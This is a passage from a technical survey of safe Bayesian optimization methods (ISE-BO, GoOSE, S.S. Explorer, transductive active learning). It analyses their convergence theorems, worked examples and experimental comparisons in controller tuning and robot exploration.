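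With noise included, the gain about the optimum is provably at most σ²/(2τ²), where σ and τ are those of the objective. For σ = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 0.02 nats. The ISE gain is at most ln 2 · σ²/τ², with the σ and τ of the safety function. The balance between the two gains therefore depends on how large each function's uncertainty is relative to its own noise. If the objective varies over a wide range and its measurements are very accurate, the gain about the optimum stays high for longer, and the algorithm turns to expansion later.

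More basically, equal amounts of information can have unequal value. Gaining 0.5 nats about the optimum may be worth almost nothing if the candidates differ by 0.01, while gaining 0.2 nats about the safety of x = 4 could lead to a much better setting. The common unit removes an arbitrary choice from the rule, but it doesn't measure how much the objective could improve. In the experiments with separate functions, Bottero and colleagues gave the objective and the safety function the same kernel settings, so they never tested ISE-BO on functions with different scales.

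### What the theorems establish

Bottero and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the certified set stops growing, ISE eventually reduces the variance at every certified point below any chosen level. Measuring a certified point with a large variance would still give information about that point's safety, so ISE would have to measure it sooner or later. The proof rules out permanently neglecting part of the certified set, but it doesn't show that the set becomes as large as it could be.

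The theorem in the later paper by Bottero and colleagues does show this, for domains with a finite number of points. With probability at least 1 − δ, ISE certifies the whole reachable safe set after at most N_S · N measurements. N_S is the number of points that are truly safe, and N is the smallest number for which

β · η⁻¹(Cγ/N) ≤ ε, with η(v) = ln 2 · exp(−c₁M²/v) · [1 − √(τ²/(2c₁v + τ²))].

The constant C = ln 2 / (τ² ln(1 + 1/τ²)) depends only on the noise, and M bounds the size of the posterior mean. The function η gives the smallest gain that ISE can obtain when the largest variance in the certified set is v. As in SafeOpt's proof, the total information is limited by γ, so the gains must shrink, and therefore v must shrink too. The factor N_S accounts for the same worst case as in SafeOpt's bound.

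The exponential in η makes the bound enormous. The proof uses M = 2β, so with β = 2, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, N has to be more than 10⁶⁵ times γ. Even if M is 1.2, which covers every mean safety value in the five-point example, N is about 20 million times γ. SafeOpt's bound with the same β, ε and τ is roughly 700γ per new point. The difference, like the gap described above, arises because the gain becomes tiny when the mean is many standard deviations from the threshold.

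The published condition also uses a variance where the proof needs a standard deviation, and correcting this makes the bound even larger. For a β that grows during the run, Bottero and colleagues plot an example in which a suitable N exists, but they don't prove that one exists in general. The theorem therefore shows that ISE finishes under certain conditions, but it gives no useful estimate of when.

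A second theorem, for the combined search, states that the best reachable point enters the certified set after at most N_S · N measurements, and that the standard deviation at that point falls to ε or less after at most (N_S + 1) · N, with a similar definition of N. But the proof replaces the MES gain with σ²(x)/(φ − μ(x))², where φ is a fixed number above every posterior mean of the objective. This expression alone ranks the points in the same order as MES with one sample m = φ, but the difference in values matters because ISE-BO compares values, not just rankings.

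In the altered example with φ = 1.8, the substitute for the MES gain is 0.25 at x = 2, and the ISE gain is 0.218 at x = 3. The rule in the theorem would therefore measure x = 2, while ISE-BO uses the actual MES gain of 0.078 and measures x = 3. The theorem thus applies to a variant of ISE-BO that differs from the algorithm in the experiments.

Both theorems rely on counting points, so neither applies to a continuous domain. But one of ISE's main attractions is that it can search a continuous domain directly, without a grid, although it has to search over x and z together.

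### Where it performs like SafeOpt

ISE-BO and SafeOpt reached similar simple regret on the 50 random two-dimensional functions, whether or not one function served as both objective and constraint. Bottero and colleagues ran SafeOpt on a 150 × 150 grid with Lipschitz constants of 0.01 and 1.0, and used the posterior-only test to certify points for both algorithms. The algorithms therefore differed in how they chose measurements, and this difference had little effect on regret for these functions.

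The 2022 experiments by Bottero and colleagues compared only how well the methods expand the safe set. They ran ISE and the first stage of StageOpt for 100 iterations on each of 100 random functions and recorded how much of the domain each method had certified as safe. ISE did at least as well as StageOpt with every Lipschitz constant they tried, and StageOpt's results depended strongly on the constant. But ISE was only about equal to the version that finds expanders by the hypothetical-measurement test. So on ordinary random functions, the benefit seems to come from replacing L with the model's own correlations, which SafeOpt can also do. In a separate test with smoother functions, ISE and StageOpt-type exploration eventually certified the same region.

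The pendulum tasks gave similar results. In a simulated cart-pole task, which involved tuning three gains without letting the pole's angle exceed 0.28 radians, ISE and StageOpt expanded the certified set at about the same rate, and both eventually certified the whole true safe set. For a simulated Furuta pendulum, Bottero and colleagues tuned two of the four gains to keep the rod upright with as little movement and effort as possible. Over 30 runs, ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed comparably, and both beat restricted MES. ISE also certified the whole safe region of a two-gain controller for an ordinary pendulum, with a speed limit of 0.5 radians per second, but that experiment did not compare it with other methods.

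The violation rates were also similar. On the random functions from 2022, the reported rates were between 0.01 and 0.05 percent. On the cart-pole task, with β = 2, they were 5.5 percent for ISE and 5.0 percent for StageOpt. Neither method reliably avoided unsafe measurements on that task, and the information-based rule offered no extra protection.

The violation table in the later paper labels its figures as percentages, but they are almost certainly fractions. A single unsafe measurement in 10,000 would be 0.01 percent, and the experiments weren't larger than that, so they couldn't have produced the lowest listed figure, 0.001, as a percentage. Read as fractions, the figures give violation rates of about 0.1 percent for ISE-BO and SafeOpt (both listed as 0.001), 0.4 percent for restricted MES (0.004) and 38 percent for unrestricted MES (0.379).

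### Where a Lipschitz constant gets in the way

ISE-BO did better than SafeOpt on the one-dimensional function whose best safe value, about 18, lies beyond a narrow safe passage where the function drops to about 0.66. The model's prior standard deviation was about 7, so with β = 2 the algorithm had to reduce σ in the passage to 0.33, less than 5 percent of its initial value, before it could classify the points there as safe.

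ISE-BO first explored the lower peak (about 11) to the left of the seed, then moved to the passage because the points beyond it still had high entropy. SafeOpt took enough measurements in the passage only if L was suitable. If L was too low or too high, SafeOpt was delayed.

A simpler function from the 2022 paper by Bottero and colleagues shows both kinds of delay. The safety function e⁻ˣ + 0.05 rises steeply to the left of the seed at 0 and approaches 0.05 on the right. If L is too small, almost every certified point counts as an expander, and StageOpt spends measurements on the left, where they are unlikely to certify new points. If L is too large, the expanders on the right disappear as soon as the mean comes close to the threshold, and expansion in that direction stops. ISE keeps measuring near the border because the correlation with uncertain points is highest there.

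Both examples support dropping L, but they are weaker evidence for the information measure itself. In each, the competitor was a SafeOpt-type rule whose value of L may have been unsuitable, and Bottero and colleagues don't report results in either example for expanders found by the hypothetical-measurement test. A user who knows a good value of L can expect a smaller advantage.

### Uneven noise

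ISE has its clearest advantage when some points are noisier than others. Tokmak and colleagues note that this is common when tuning real systems, because the noise often depends strongly on the chosen parameters. ISE accounts for this by including the noise variance τ² at x in the formula for q. The widest-interval rule doesn't account for the noise in the next measurement, so it can choose a point where measuring would provide little information.

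Suppose the noise at x = 3 in the five-point example has a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, with the current intervals unchanged. Then q falls from 0.576 to 0.32 and the gain from 0.218 to 0.108. ISE now measures x = 1, where the gain is still 0.115. SafeOpt and StageOpt make the same choices as before because the widths don't change.

A noisy point can delay the widest-interval rule for a long time, because its interval shrinks slowly and stays among the widest. In the four- and six-dimensional tests by Bottero and colleagues, the noise variance was 0.05 in one half of the domain and 0.5 in the other. The function is symmetric, with the seed in the middle and an equally high peak on each side. It drops to about 0.42 on the straight path from the seed to either peak. With β = 2, certifying a point with that value as safe requires a σ of 0.21 or less. If σ starts at 1 and neighbouring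 points provide no information, reaching 0.21 takes 2 measurements in the quiet half and 11 in the noisy half.

ISE-BO reached lower regret than the SafeOpt-type methods in both tests, averaged over 30 runs. Those methods measured the two halves about equally often and stayed in a smaller region around the seed. One of them used the hypothetical-measurement test instead of a Lipschitz constant, so dropping the constant doesn't fully explain ISE-BO's advantage. Bottero and colleagues had found the same pattern for ISE in nine and ten dimensions, over 70 runs. In all these tests, every method searched along randomly chosen lines because a full grid would have been far too large.

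The test function favours a rule that avoids noise. Since the two peaks are equally high, an algorithm can ignore the noisy half and still find the best value. If the only high peak were in the noisy half, ISE's preference for accurate measurements could delay the search, at least until further measurements in the quiet half would add little information. The function also never falls below 0.2, so every point is safe and the algorithm only has to prove it. The results show that knowing the noise can speed up expansion, but a less symmetric function would be a harder test of how much this helps to find the optimum.

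ISE also requires the size of the noise at each point, and its closed form assumes Gaussian noise. Tokmak and colleagues instead put the information about noise into the confidence intervals and kept the widest-interval rule. Since their change affects which points the algorithm may measure and ISE affects how it chooses among them, a user could in principle combine the two, though the closed-form gain would then be only an approximation for heavy-tailed noise.

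## Goal-oriented safe exploration: expand only where the optimizer wants to go

SafeOpt, StageOpt and ISE choose their expansion measurements without checking whether the point they might certify could have a good objective value. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), in which an ordinary optimizer first proposes a point to measure. GoOSE then takes safety measurements only to find out whether that point can be certified as safe.

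### How the wrapper works

Turchetta and colleagues call the ordinary optimizer the oracle. It can be any existing rule, such as GP-UCB, and doesn't have to account for safety. GoOSE limits the oracle's choice to the optimistic safe set, the points that could still turn out to be certifiable. If the oracle proposes a certified point, GoOSE measures the objective there and gets the next proposal. Otherwise, GoOSE measures the safety function at certified points until the proposed point either becomes certified or drops out of the optimistic set. If it becomes certified, GoOSE measures it. If it drops out, the oracle has to propose another point.

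GoOSE builds both sets by starting from the certified points and adding new points in rounds until no more pass. The certified set grows by pessimistic expansion, which is the usual Lipschitz test. Optimistic expansion replaces the lower bound in that test with the upper bound and subtracts the accuracy ε, so it adds x' if some point x already in the set satisfies

u(x) − L·d(x, x') − ε ≥ 0.

Because each round builds on the last, a single measurement can certify a chain of points. An earlier method by the same authors ran only one round per measurement, so a chain of m points took m − 1 iterations. The rounds also let the oracle propose a point several steps beyond the border, while SafeOpt's expander test covers only one step. When the algorithm has to travel between points, both sets also exclude any point it can't reach and return from without leaving the set.

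To choose a safety measurement, GoOSE gives every uncertified point in the optimistic set a priority, which should be high if the point matters for reaching the proposal. It checks these points in order of priority until it finds a target that some certified point could certify directly, according to SafeOpt's expander test. Only certified points with a safety interval wider than ε are eligible. If several eligible points pass the test for that target, GoOSE measures the one with the widest interval, as StageOpt does for the whole border.

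### The five-point example

Let L = 1 and ε = 0.1. The certified set is {1, 2, 3}. The optimistic test gives 1.4 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.3 at x = 4 and 1.7 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 at x = 0, so all five points are in the optimistic set. With GP-UCB as the oracle, the algorithm proposes x = 4, where the upper bound on the objective is 3.5.

Since x = 4 isn't certified, it becomes the target with the highest priority. Only x = 3 passes the expander test for this target, so GoOSE measures there. The point x = 1 has the widest safety interval, but it fails the test, which gives 1.7 − 3 = −1.3.

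Under the same assumptions as the StageOpt run, two measurements at x = 3 raise the lower bound there to 1.04, which certifies x = 4 as safe, so GoOSE measures x = 4 on its third trial.

| Rule | First trial at x = 4 | Trials at x = 1 before that | Average regret over six trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoOSE | 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| SafeOpt | 6 | 2 | 0.8 |
| StageOpt | 7 | 4 | 1.27 |

The figure of 0.2 includes one return to x = 3. In the original algorithm, safety measurements don't record the objective, so after the third trial the upper bound on the objective at x = 3 is still 2.3, higher than the 2.2 at x = 4. GP-UCB therefore proposes x = 3 once and then stays at x = 4. It never proposes x = 0, where the upper bound is 0.8, so x = 0 is never certified.

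### The role of ε

Without ε, GoOSE could spend a long time on a proposal that narrowly fails to qualify as safe. Suppose the true safety value at x = 3 is 0.9, so that x = 4 can't be certified with L = 1. The proposal stays in the optimistic set as long as the upper bound at x = 3 is at least 1.1. One measurement lowers this bound to 1.08, so GoOSE drops x = 4. If ε were 0, the bound would have to fall below 1.0, which takes four measurements.

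The drawback is that GoOSE also rules out some points that more measurements would have certified. If the true value at x = 3 is 1.05, GoOSE rules out x = 4 after 15 measurements, although two more would have raised the lower bound at x = 3 to 1.0. A proposal that GoOSE has ruled out may therefore still be safe, but safety measurements of accuracy ε aren't guaranteed to certify it.

The accuracy ε also ensures that GoOSE eventually settles every proposal. As in SafeOpt's convergence argument, once no certified point has an interval wider than ε, every point that passes the optimistic test also passes the pessimistic one. So while a proposal is unsettled, GoOSE still has a useful point to measure.

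### Choosing the priorities

The proposed point is often too far away to be certified directly. Suppose the row continues to x = 5, where the upper bound on the objective is highest, and everything else stays the same. The upper safety bound at x = 4 is 1.9, and 1.9 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so x = 5 is in the optimistic set. But no certified point could certify x = 5, since the test from x = 3 gives 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. If x = 4 is the next priority, GoOSE measures x = 3 to certify x = 4. Once x = 4 is certified, GoOSE can use it to certify x = 5.

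Turchetta and colleagues suggest ranking targets by the length of the shortest path from the target to the proposal that stays inside the optimistic set. A target with no such path comes last. In the extended row, if each step has a length of 1, the path from x = 4 has a length of 1 and the path from x = 0 has a length of 5.

The user can choose the penalty for each step. If the penalty rises with distance, the path consists of short hops, each of which is easy to certify. If it is the inverse of the mutual information between a point and the proposal, the path runs through points that are informative about the proposal's safety. With constant priorities, every target counts equally, and the expansion matches that of the authors' earlier method, which ignores the goal.

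### Why the worst case is no better than full exploration

The theorem holds for any choice of priorities. If the confidence intervals use a valid β, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured point is safe and GoOSE fully determines the reachable safe set within a bounded number of safety measurements. The bound is the same as SafeOpt's, except that N + 1 is replaced by N, the number of points reachable with perfect measurements. With the earlier figures, this lowers the bound from about 187,000 measurements to about 156,000, so the guarantee is practically the same.

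The bound on measurements could hardly be much better, because the theorem covers every oracle and every set of priorities, including the constant priorities of the earlier method. An oracle might propose each uncertified point in turn, and GoOSE would then have to settle all of them. Turchetta and colleagues point out that GoOSE takes this many measurements only if the oracle requires it, but they don't prove a smaller bound for less demanding oracles. The theorem therefore doesn't show the algorithm's main advantage, and evidence for it has to come from experiments.

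A corollary states that, apart from the safety measurements, a deterministic optimization oracle chooses the same points as it would if its domain had been restricted to the usable points from the start. GP-UCB, for example, scores each point separately, so removing unavailable points doesn't change the order of the rest. If the oracle's average regret tends to zero on a known domain, it also does under GoOSE, because the number of safety measurements is limited.

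The Lipschitz constant in the theorem isn't a slope that an engineer could read off a machine. Turchetta and colleagues measure distance through the kernel, as

d(x, x') = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x') + k(x', x')),

and L is then B, the bound on the function's norm. For a kernel with variance 1, two points with correlation 0.8 are 0.63 apart. If B is 10, as in the experiment by Fiedler and colleagues, certifying one of them requires a lower bound of 6.3 at the other, which is more than six prior standard deviations. In their own experiments, Turchetta and colleagues use confidence intervals with β = 3 to define the certified set and the expanders, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

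### Average regret against SafeOpt and StageOpt

Turchetta and colleagues compared the three algorithms on functions drawn from a Gaussian process, 40 on a line of 200 points and 10 on a 25 × 25 grid. GoOSE used GP-UCB as its oracle. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, and the functions had a prior standard deviation of 1. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than that of the other two algorithms in both cases, and its advantage was larger in two dimensions, where there are more irrelevant border points. The paper plots the regret but doesn't give numbers for the gap.

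The test favours GoOSE because one function served as both objective and safety function. The safety function reaches its threshold at the final border of the safe region, so the objective also has its lowest safe values there. If the threshold is 0 and the best reachable value is 2, each measurement at that border adds about 2 to the total regret, the most any safe point can add. SafeOpt and StageOpt measure there by design. If the objective were unrelated to the safety function, a measurement at the border would add no more regret on average than one at a random safe point.

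Using the same function for the objective and safety also makes the oracle's proposals easier to certify. A point with a high upper bound on the objective then has an equally high upper bound on safety, so GP-UCB tends to propose points that have a good chance of being safe. If the two functions are unrelated, the most promising point may lie in an unsafe region, and GoOSE then has to use measurements to rule it out.

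Measuring average regret also favours GoOSE. After six trials of the five-point example, GoOSE and SafeOpt both have a simple regret of 0. Turchetta and colleagues don't report simple regret for their random functions. Their results support GoOSE for users who care about the outcome of every trial, but they don't show whether it finds the best setting sooner.

The comparison also lacks a useful baseline, plain GP-UCB restricted to the certified set. It might have come close to GoOSE here, since restricted MES did about as well as SafeOpt on random functions when one function was both the objective and the safety constraint. Without that baseline, the comparison shows that expanding everywhere is wasteful but not how much expanding towards a goal helps.

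### Finding a safe path on a map

The second set of experiments separates the goal from the safety function. An agent on a grid has to find a safe path to a fixed destination, and some moves between neighbouring cells are unsafe. Because the destination is given, GoOSE needs no oracle. It ranks each target by an estimate of the shortest route through it. The estimate adds the distance to the target through certified cells to the distance from there to the destination through the optimistic set. The second distance has a weight greater than 1, which favours completing a first path early.

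GoOSE was compared with two other methods. SMDP, an earlier method by the same researchers, expands the safe set without regard to the destination. SEO, a 2018 method by Wachi and colleagues, explores toward the destination but can't guarantee finding a safe path if one exists. On 800 random maps with sides of 20 to 90 cells, SMDP needed about 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find its first path. This result is better evidence for goal-directed expansion than the regret curves, because GoOSE with constant priorities would explore almost exactly as SMDP does, except that its certified set can grow by several rounds of expansion at once.

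The third test simulated a rover on Mars, using terrain models of 16 sites with four start-destination pairs at each. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but its limit in the experiment was 25. The results are averages relative to SMDP, and lower is better.

| Measure, as a share of SMDP's | GoOSE | SEO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples to find the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Exploration cost | 12.7% | 0.7% |
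| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest samples, but its exploration cost, the cost of the trajectory the agent follows while exploring, was about 18 times SEO's. SEO is designed to keep this cost low, whereas GoOSE chooses the next place to measure by its relevance to the destination, even if the rover has to cross the map to get there. For a real rover, a long drive may well be worse than an extra slope measurement, in which case SEO would be the better choice despite its missing guarantee.

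Turchetta and colleagues say it would be easy to include travel in the priorities, for example by ranking distant targets lower, but they didn't test this. The problem doesn't arise in controller tuning, because switching from one setting to another usually takes no extra effort.

The Mars results also depend on prior data. Before the run, the experimenters fitted the model's parameters to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on each map. They suggest that satellite images could supply such data in practice.

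### What stays uncertified

GoOSE saves measurements by not certifying some points, such as x = 0 in the example. This does no harm as long as the objective stays the same and the oracle's model of it is right.

If the goal changes, the algorithm has to do the expansion it skipped. Suppose the row continues to the left with 20 safe points, each taking two measurements to certify, and the user later chooses an objective whose optimum is at the far left. GoOSE then needs about 40 measurements to get there, while StageOpt would already have certified those points. The total is no greater than if GoOSE had expanded to the left at the start, and if the goal never changes, GoOSE saves all 40. Postponing expansion is mainly a disadvantage when measurements become more expensive later, for instance once a machine has left the test bench, or when the new optimum is needed at once.

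A misleading oracle is harder to detect. If the objective at x = 0 is 2.5 but the model puts its upper bound at 0.8, GP-UCB never proposes x = 0 and GoOSE never expands towards it. An algorithm that explores the whole safe region might correct the mistake. SafeOpt records the objective at every expander it measures, so a reading far outside the model's interval would show the user that the model was wrong. StageOpt offers the same protection only if the user records the objective during the first stage.

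GoOSE saves few measurements when the oracle is too optimistic. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and β = 3, the objective has an upper bound of 3 at any point where the data give no information about it. GP-UCB ranks such a point above a certified one with a known value of 2.5, so it will propose unexplored points in every direction until GoOSE has certified or ruled out each of them. In the example, GoOSE could skip x = 0 only because the upper bound on the objective there was already low. If that bound had been 3.0, GP-UCB would have proposed x = 0 right after x = 4.

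The quality of the prior therefore affects both the size of GoOSE's certified set and the oracle's proposals. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) warn that an overly cautious prior makes safe optimization require far more measurements, while one that overestimates the function's smoothness risks safety violations. They learn the prior from data on similar systems, such as earlier tuning runs on the same robot under other conditions. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made established safe methods converge faster without compromising safety. Because their method supplies the model's prior, users can combine it with different acquisition rules.

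### Tuning controllers

In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) adapted GoOSE to a rotary drive, a positioning device common in the semiconductor industry. They tuned three controller parameters to minimize the average position error, with limits on vibration and on the largest error.

The considerably modified algorithm certifies points with the posterior-only test and, in the optimistic test, replaces L with the steepness of the model's mean at x. An error in this estimate can make the algorithm pursue a hopeless proposal or overlook a good one, but it can't lead to an unsafe measurement, because the optimistic set only determines what the oracle may propose.

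The oracle also searches only the points that a single step could certify, a set that is faster to compute than the full optimistic set. This version therefore can't choose a distant point and expand toward it over several steps, as GoOSE does in the extended row. To expand, it measures the eligible border point nearest to the proposal rather than the one with the widest interval.

In a simulation with ten runs, König and colleagues compared their version of GoOSE with constrained Bayesian optimization, which models the limits but may still test settings that break them. Both methods found equally good controllers. GoOSE took a median of 35.5 iterations and broke no limits. The constrained method took about half as many, 18, but 27.8 percent of its iterations up to that point broke a limit, some by a wide margin. The experiment doesn't show whether expanding toward a goal helps, because it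 included neither SafeOpt nor StageOpt.

König and colleagues mainly wanted to retune the drive when conditions change, so they gave the model an extra input describing those conditions, such as the load. The model could then use measurements under one load to make predictions for another. On the real drive, they changed an internal gain every 50 iterations, for five settings in all. The algorithm didn't converge under the first setting, but converged in 16 iterations under the last. In another test, they increased the friction by wrapping elastic bands around the axis, and the position error returned almost to its earlier level within 10 iterations. Neither test on the drive broke a limit.

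Without the extra input, the algorithm did break limits. In one simulation the load doubled, which made aggressive controllers safe, and then returned to its original value, but the algorithm still treated those controllers as certified. A change in conditions can therefore make safe points unsafe, which is a more serious problem than the points GoOSE leaves uncertified. The extra input addresses this problem only if the user can measure what has changed and knows at least one safe controller for every condition.

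Later work on precision machines has continued to use GoOSE. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024) describes a version that tunes a stage with nanometre precision during operation, running the optimization in parallel with the controller. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023), Zagorowska, König and colleagues used König's tuning algorithm as a benchmark for a version of SafeOpt that keeps the original selection rule but replaces the grid search with numerical solvers. They report 30 percent better tracking than "a state-of-the-art safe learning algorithm" on an industrial motion system. The solvers can find more precise values than a grid search, so the gain may have little to do with how the algorithms divide their measurements.

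### When a move can miss its target

GoOSE assumes that the algorithm measures exactly the point it has chosen, but a robot on sand or ice may skid to a different one. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) keeps GoOSE's method of choosing targets and expanders but adds two conditions to the certified set. Every place where a move might end must be safe, and the robot must be able to return from each of them to the earlier certified set, however the later moves turn out.

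Their algorithm, S.S. Explorer, applies both conditions exactly on a grid. In continuous spaces, it approximates the first and drops the second, so the robot may get stuck but should still avoid unsafe places. The experiments compared it with a version of GoOSE that checked the intended next position before each move. On the grid, a move went as intended only 35 percent of the time and otherwise ended in one of the two adjacent diagonal cells. In the third setting, a simulated robot arm had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping any too far.

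| Setting | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, 80 trials | GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| | S.S. Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 trials | GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | S.S. Explorer, falling β | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Containers, 55 trials | GoOSE, falling β | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | S.S. Explorer, falling β | 81.8% | 3.6% |

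Both methods choose their measurements in the same way, so these differences come from how each defines the certified set. GoOSE's violation rates are high because its assumptions don't hold here, and SafeOpt or StageOpt would have the same problem if they had to move a robot under these conditions.

In the continuous setting with a fixed β, about 23 percent of S.S. Explorer's runs neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. Shinde and colleagues therefore tested a version that multiplies β by 0.99 whenever it finds no target, down to a minimum of 1.45. This cut the share of unfinished runs to less than 2 percent but raised the violation rate by about 3 percentage points. According to the model, a point that only just passes the test at β = 1.45 has about a 7 percent chance of being unsafe, so the user gives up part of the safety guarantee to reach the goal.

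In the container task, assuming slightly more randomness in the robot's moves eliminated the violations but lowered the success rate to 76.4 percent. Shinde and colleagues also ran the method on a real arm, with snack tubes weighted with rocks and foam. The arm reached the far side of the table in both arrangements they showed, without tipping any tube past the limit. On the real arm, they compared the method only with a controller that headed straight for the goal and knocked the tubes over.

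## Measuring for the sake of points that could be optimal

GoOSE works towards one proposed point at a time, so a poor proposal can use up many measurements. Transductive active learning, the approach of Hübotter and colleagues, instead keeps a set of all the points whose values matter, including points that the algorithm is not yet allowed to measure. It then chooses the permitted measurement that most reduces the uncertainty about that set.

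### The target set and the sample set

In safe optimization, the permitted measurements form the sample set, which is the certified set under the posterior-only test. The target set contains every point x, certified or not, that could be both safe and optimal:

u_s(x) ≥ 0 and u_f(x) ≥ max l_f(x'), over all certified x'.

In the five-point example, all five points could still be safe, because even x = 0 and x = 4 have upper safety bounds of 1.9. The best lower bound on the objective is 1.0, at x = 2. The objective's upper bounds at x = 0 and x = 1 are 0.8 and 0.6, so the algorithm rules out these two points as possible optima. The targets are x = 2, 3 and 4, and the algorithm may measure x = 1, 2 and 3.

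The paper's main text defines the certified set with the upper safety bound, which would let the algorithm measure x = 0 and x = 4 immediately. The proofs show that the definition should use the lower bound.

This one set replaces both SafeOpt's maximizers and its expanders. The certified targets, x = 2 and x = 3, are exactly SafeOpt's maximizers. The uncertified target, x = 4, is the reason to expand the safe set, and x = 3 is worth measuring partly because it is informative about x = 4. SafeOpt also counts x = 1 as an expander because measuring it could certify x = 0. Here x = 0 isn't a target, so information about it doesn't make x = 1 more worth measuring.

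Changing the target set changes the algorithm's purpose. If the targets are all the uncertified points that might be safe, the algorithm expands in every direction, like the first stage of StageOpt. If every target is already certified safe, the algorithm has no reason to expand. The target set requires only upper and lower bounds, so a user could in principle construct it from newer kinds of confidence interval, such as those in the scenario-based method of Tokmak and colleagues.

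### An entropy version and a variance version

Hübotter and colleagues give two formulas for choosing the measurement. ITL (information-based transductive learning) maximizes the mutual information between the measurement and the values at all the targets:

next x = the certified x that maximizes ½ ln(det V / det Vₓ).

V is the model's covariance matrix for the targets, and Vₓ is the same matrix after a measurement at x. VTL (variance-based transductive learning) minimizes the sum of the variances that remain at the targets. With q(x, z) = ρ²σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + τ²), as in the ISE formula, this means

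next x = the certified x that maximizes Σ q(x, z)σ²(z), over all targets z.

Each formula describes a single function. If the objective and the safety function have independent models, one can compute the score for each and add the two. In the example, suppose again that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for both functions, and that the safety values have a correlation of 0.8 between x = 3 and x = 4 and 0.6 between x = 0 and x = 1. All other pairs of safety values are uncorrelated, and so are the objective values at different points.

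| Measured point | ITL score | VTL score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 1.15 | 0.04 |
| x = 3 | 2.44 | 0.56 |

Both rules measure x = 3. A safety reading of 1.2 there certifies x = 4 as safe, and both rules measure x = 4 next. If the objective readings are 1.6 at x = 3 and 2.0 at x = 4, the lower bound at x = 4 narrowly exceeds the upper bound at every other point, so x = 4 is the only target left after two trials.

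VTL and ITL both choose x = 3, but for different reasons. x = 3 scores high under VTL mainly because measuring there would reduce the safety variance at x = 4 by 0.37. Under ITL, the correlation with x = 4 adds nothing to the score. Because x = 3 is a target, its measurement depends on the targets only through the value at x = 3, so each function contributes ½ ln(1 + σ²(x)/τ²). ITL therefore ranks certified targets by their own uncertainty relative to the noise, much as SafeOpt does. Correlations with other targets affect the score only for certified points that aren't targets.

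The difference matters in the altered example, where the objective interval at x = 3 is [0.2, 0.9]. There, x = 3 is no longer a target, but measuring it is still the way to certify x = 4. VTL scores x = 3 at 0.37 and x = 2 at 0.04, so it measures x = 3 first. ITL scores x = 3 at 0.43 and x = 2 at 1.15, so it measures x = 2 twice before measuring x = 3. Part of ITL's score for x = 2 comes from learning the exact safety value there, although x = 2 is already clearly safe.

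VTL's weakness is that it adds variances, which depend on units. If the user converts the safety values in the altered example from centimetres to decimetres, the VTL score at x = 3 falls from 0.37 to 0.004 and VTL measures x = 2 instead, while ITL's scores don't change. With separate functions, VTL therefore needs the same kind of rescaling as SafeOpt.

ITL and VTL also treat groups of similar targets differently. Hübotter and colleagues describe an example with ten points, nine of them highly correlated and one nearly independent with a slightly larger variance. ITL measures the independent point, while a close relative of VTL measures one of the nine because that reduces the variance at all of them. VTL would also measure one of the nine. On a fine grid, VTL therefore gives more weight to a large region of possible optima than to a small one.

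### Expansion that takes more than one measurement

Under SafeOpt's hypothetical-measurement test, a point is an expander only if one good result there could certify a new point as safe. Suppose x = 4 has two certified neighbours. Each neighbour's safety value has a correlation of 0.5 with the value at x = 4, and the two neighbours' values are uncorrelated with each other. A result at the top of the confidence interval at one neighbour would leave the lower bound at x = 4 at −0.29, which is too low to certify it, so neither neighbour is an expander. Such results at both neighbours would raise the bound to 0.77 and certify x = 4. If neither neighbour is a maximizer, SafeOpt never measures them. ITL and VTL give both neighbours a positive score, because measuring either one reduces the uncertainty at x = 4.

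With a suitable kernel, the posterior-only test can expand the safe set to points beyond an unsafe region. The Lipschitz test can't, because whenever it certifies a point from a reference point, it also certifies every point on the line between them. Hübotter and colleagues demonstrate this difference on a wave-shaped function with three safe bumps, two of them known to be safe at the start. The model's kernel included the wave shape, so measurements on one bump were informative about the others. Over 100 measurements, ITL found the third bump and SafeOpt didn't.

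ITL also measured in a different place, at the top of a bump, whereas SafeOpt measured near the border of the safe set. If the unknown function is a·sin(x) and the noise is 0.1, a measurement at the top determines a to within about 0.1, but one where sin(x) = 0.2 only to within about 0.5. The experiment used all uncertified, possibly safe points as targets, so it concerns expansion, not optimization. The result also depends on the function's shape being built into the model. With an ordinary kernel, whose correlations fade with distance, a wide unsafe stretch would still stop the algorithm.

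### What the convergence results guarantee

Write η(z) for the irreducible uncertainty at z, expressed as a standard deviation, which no measurement at certified points can remove. For a fixed target set and a fixed sample set, Hübotter and colleagues prove that, after n measurements chosen by ITL or VTL, every target satisfies

σ²(z) ≤ η²(z) + Cγ_A/√n,

where γ_A is the most information that n permitted measurements could provide about the targets. For certified targets, η is zero and the second term shrinks faster, in proportion to γ_A/n. A smaller target set usually means a smaller γ_A and a better bound, which is the theoretical argument for leaving out points that can't be optimal.

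As in SafeOpt's proof, the total information is limited, so the gain from the best single measurement must shrink. The proof then shows that, for each target, a limited group of certified measurements would provide nearly all the available information about it. If no single measurement would add much information, neither would the group, so the variance at the target must be close to its minimum.

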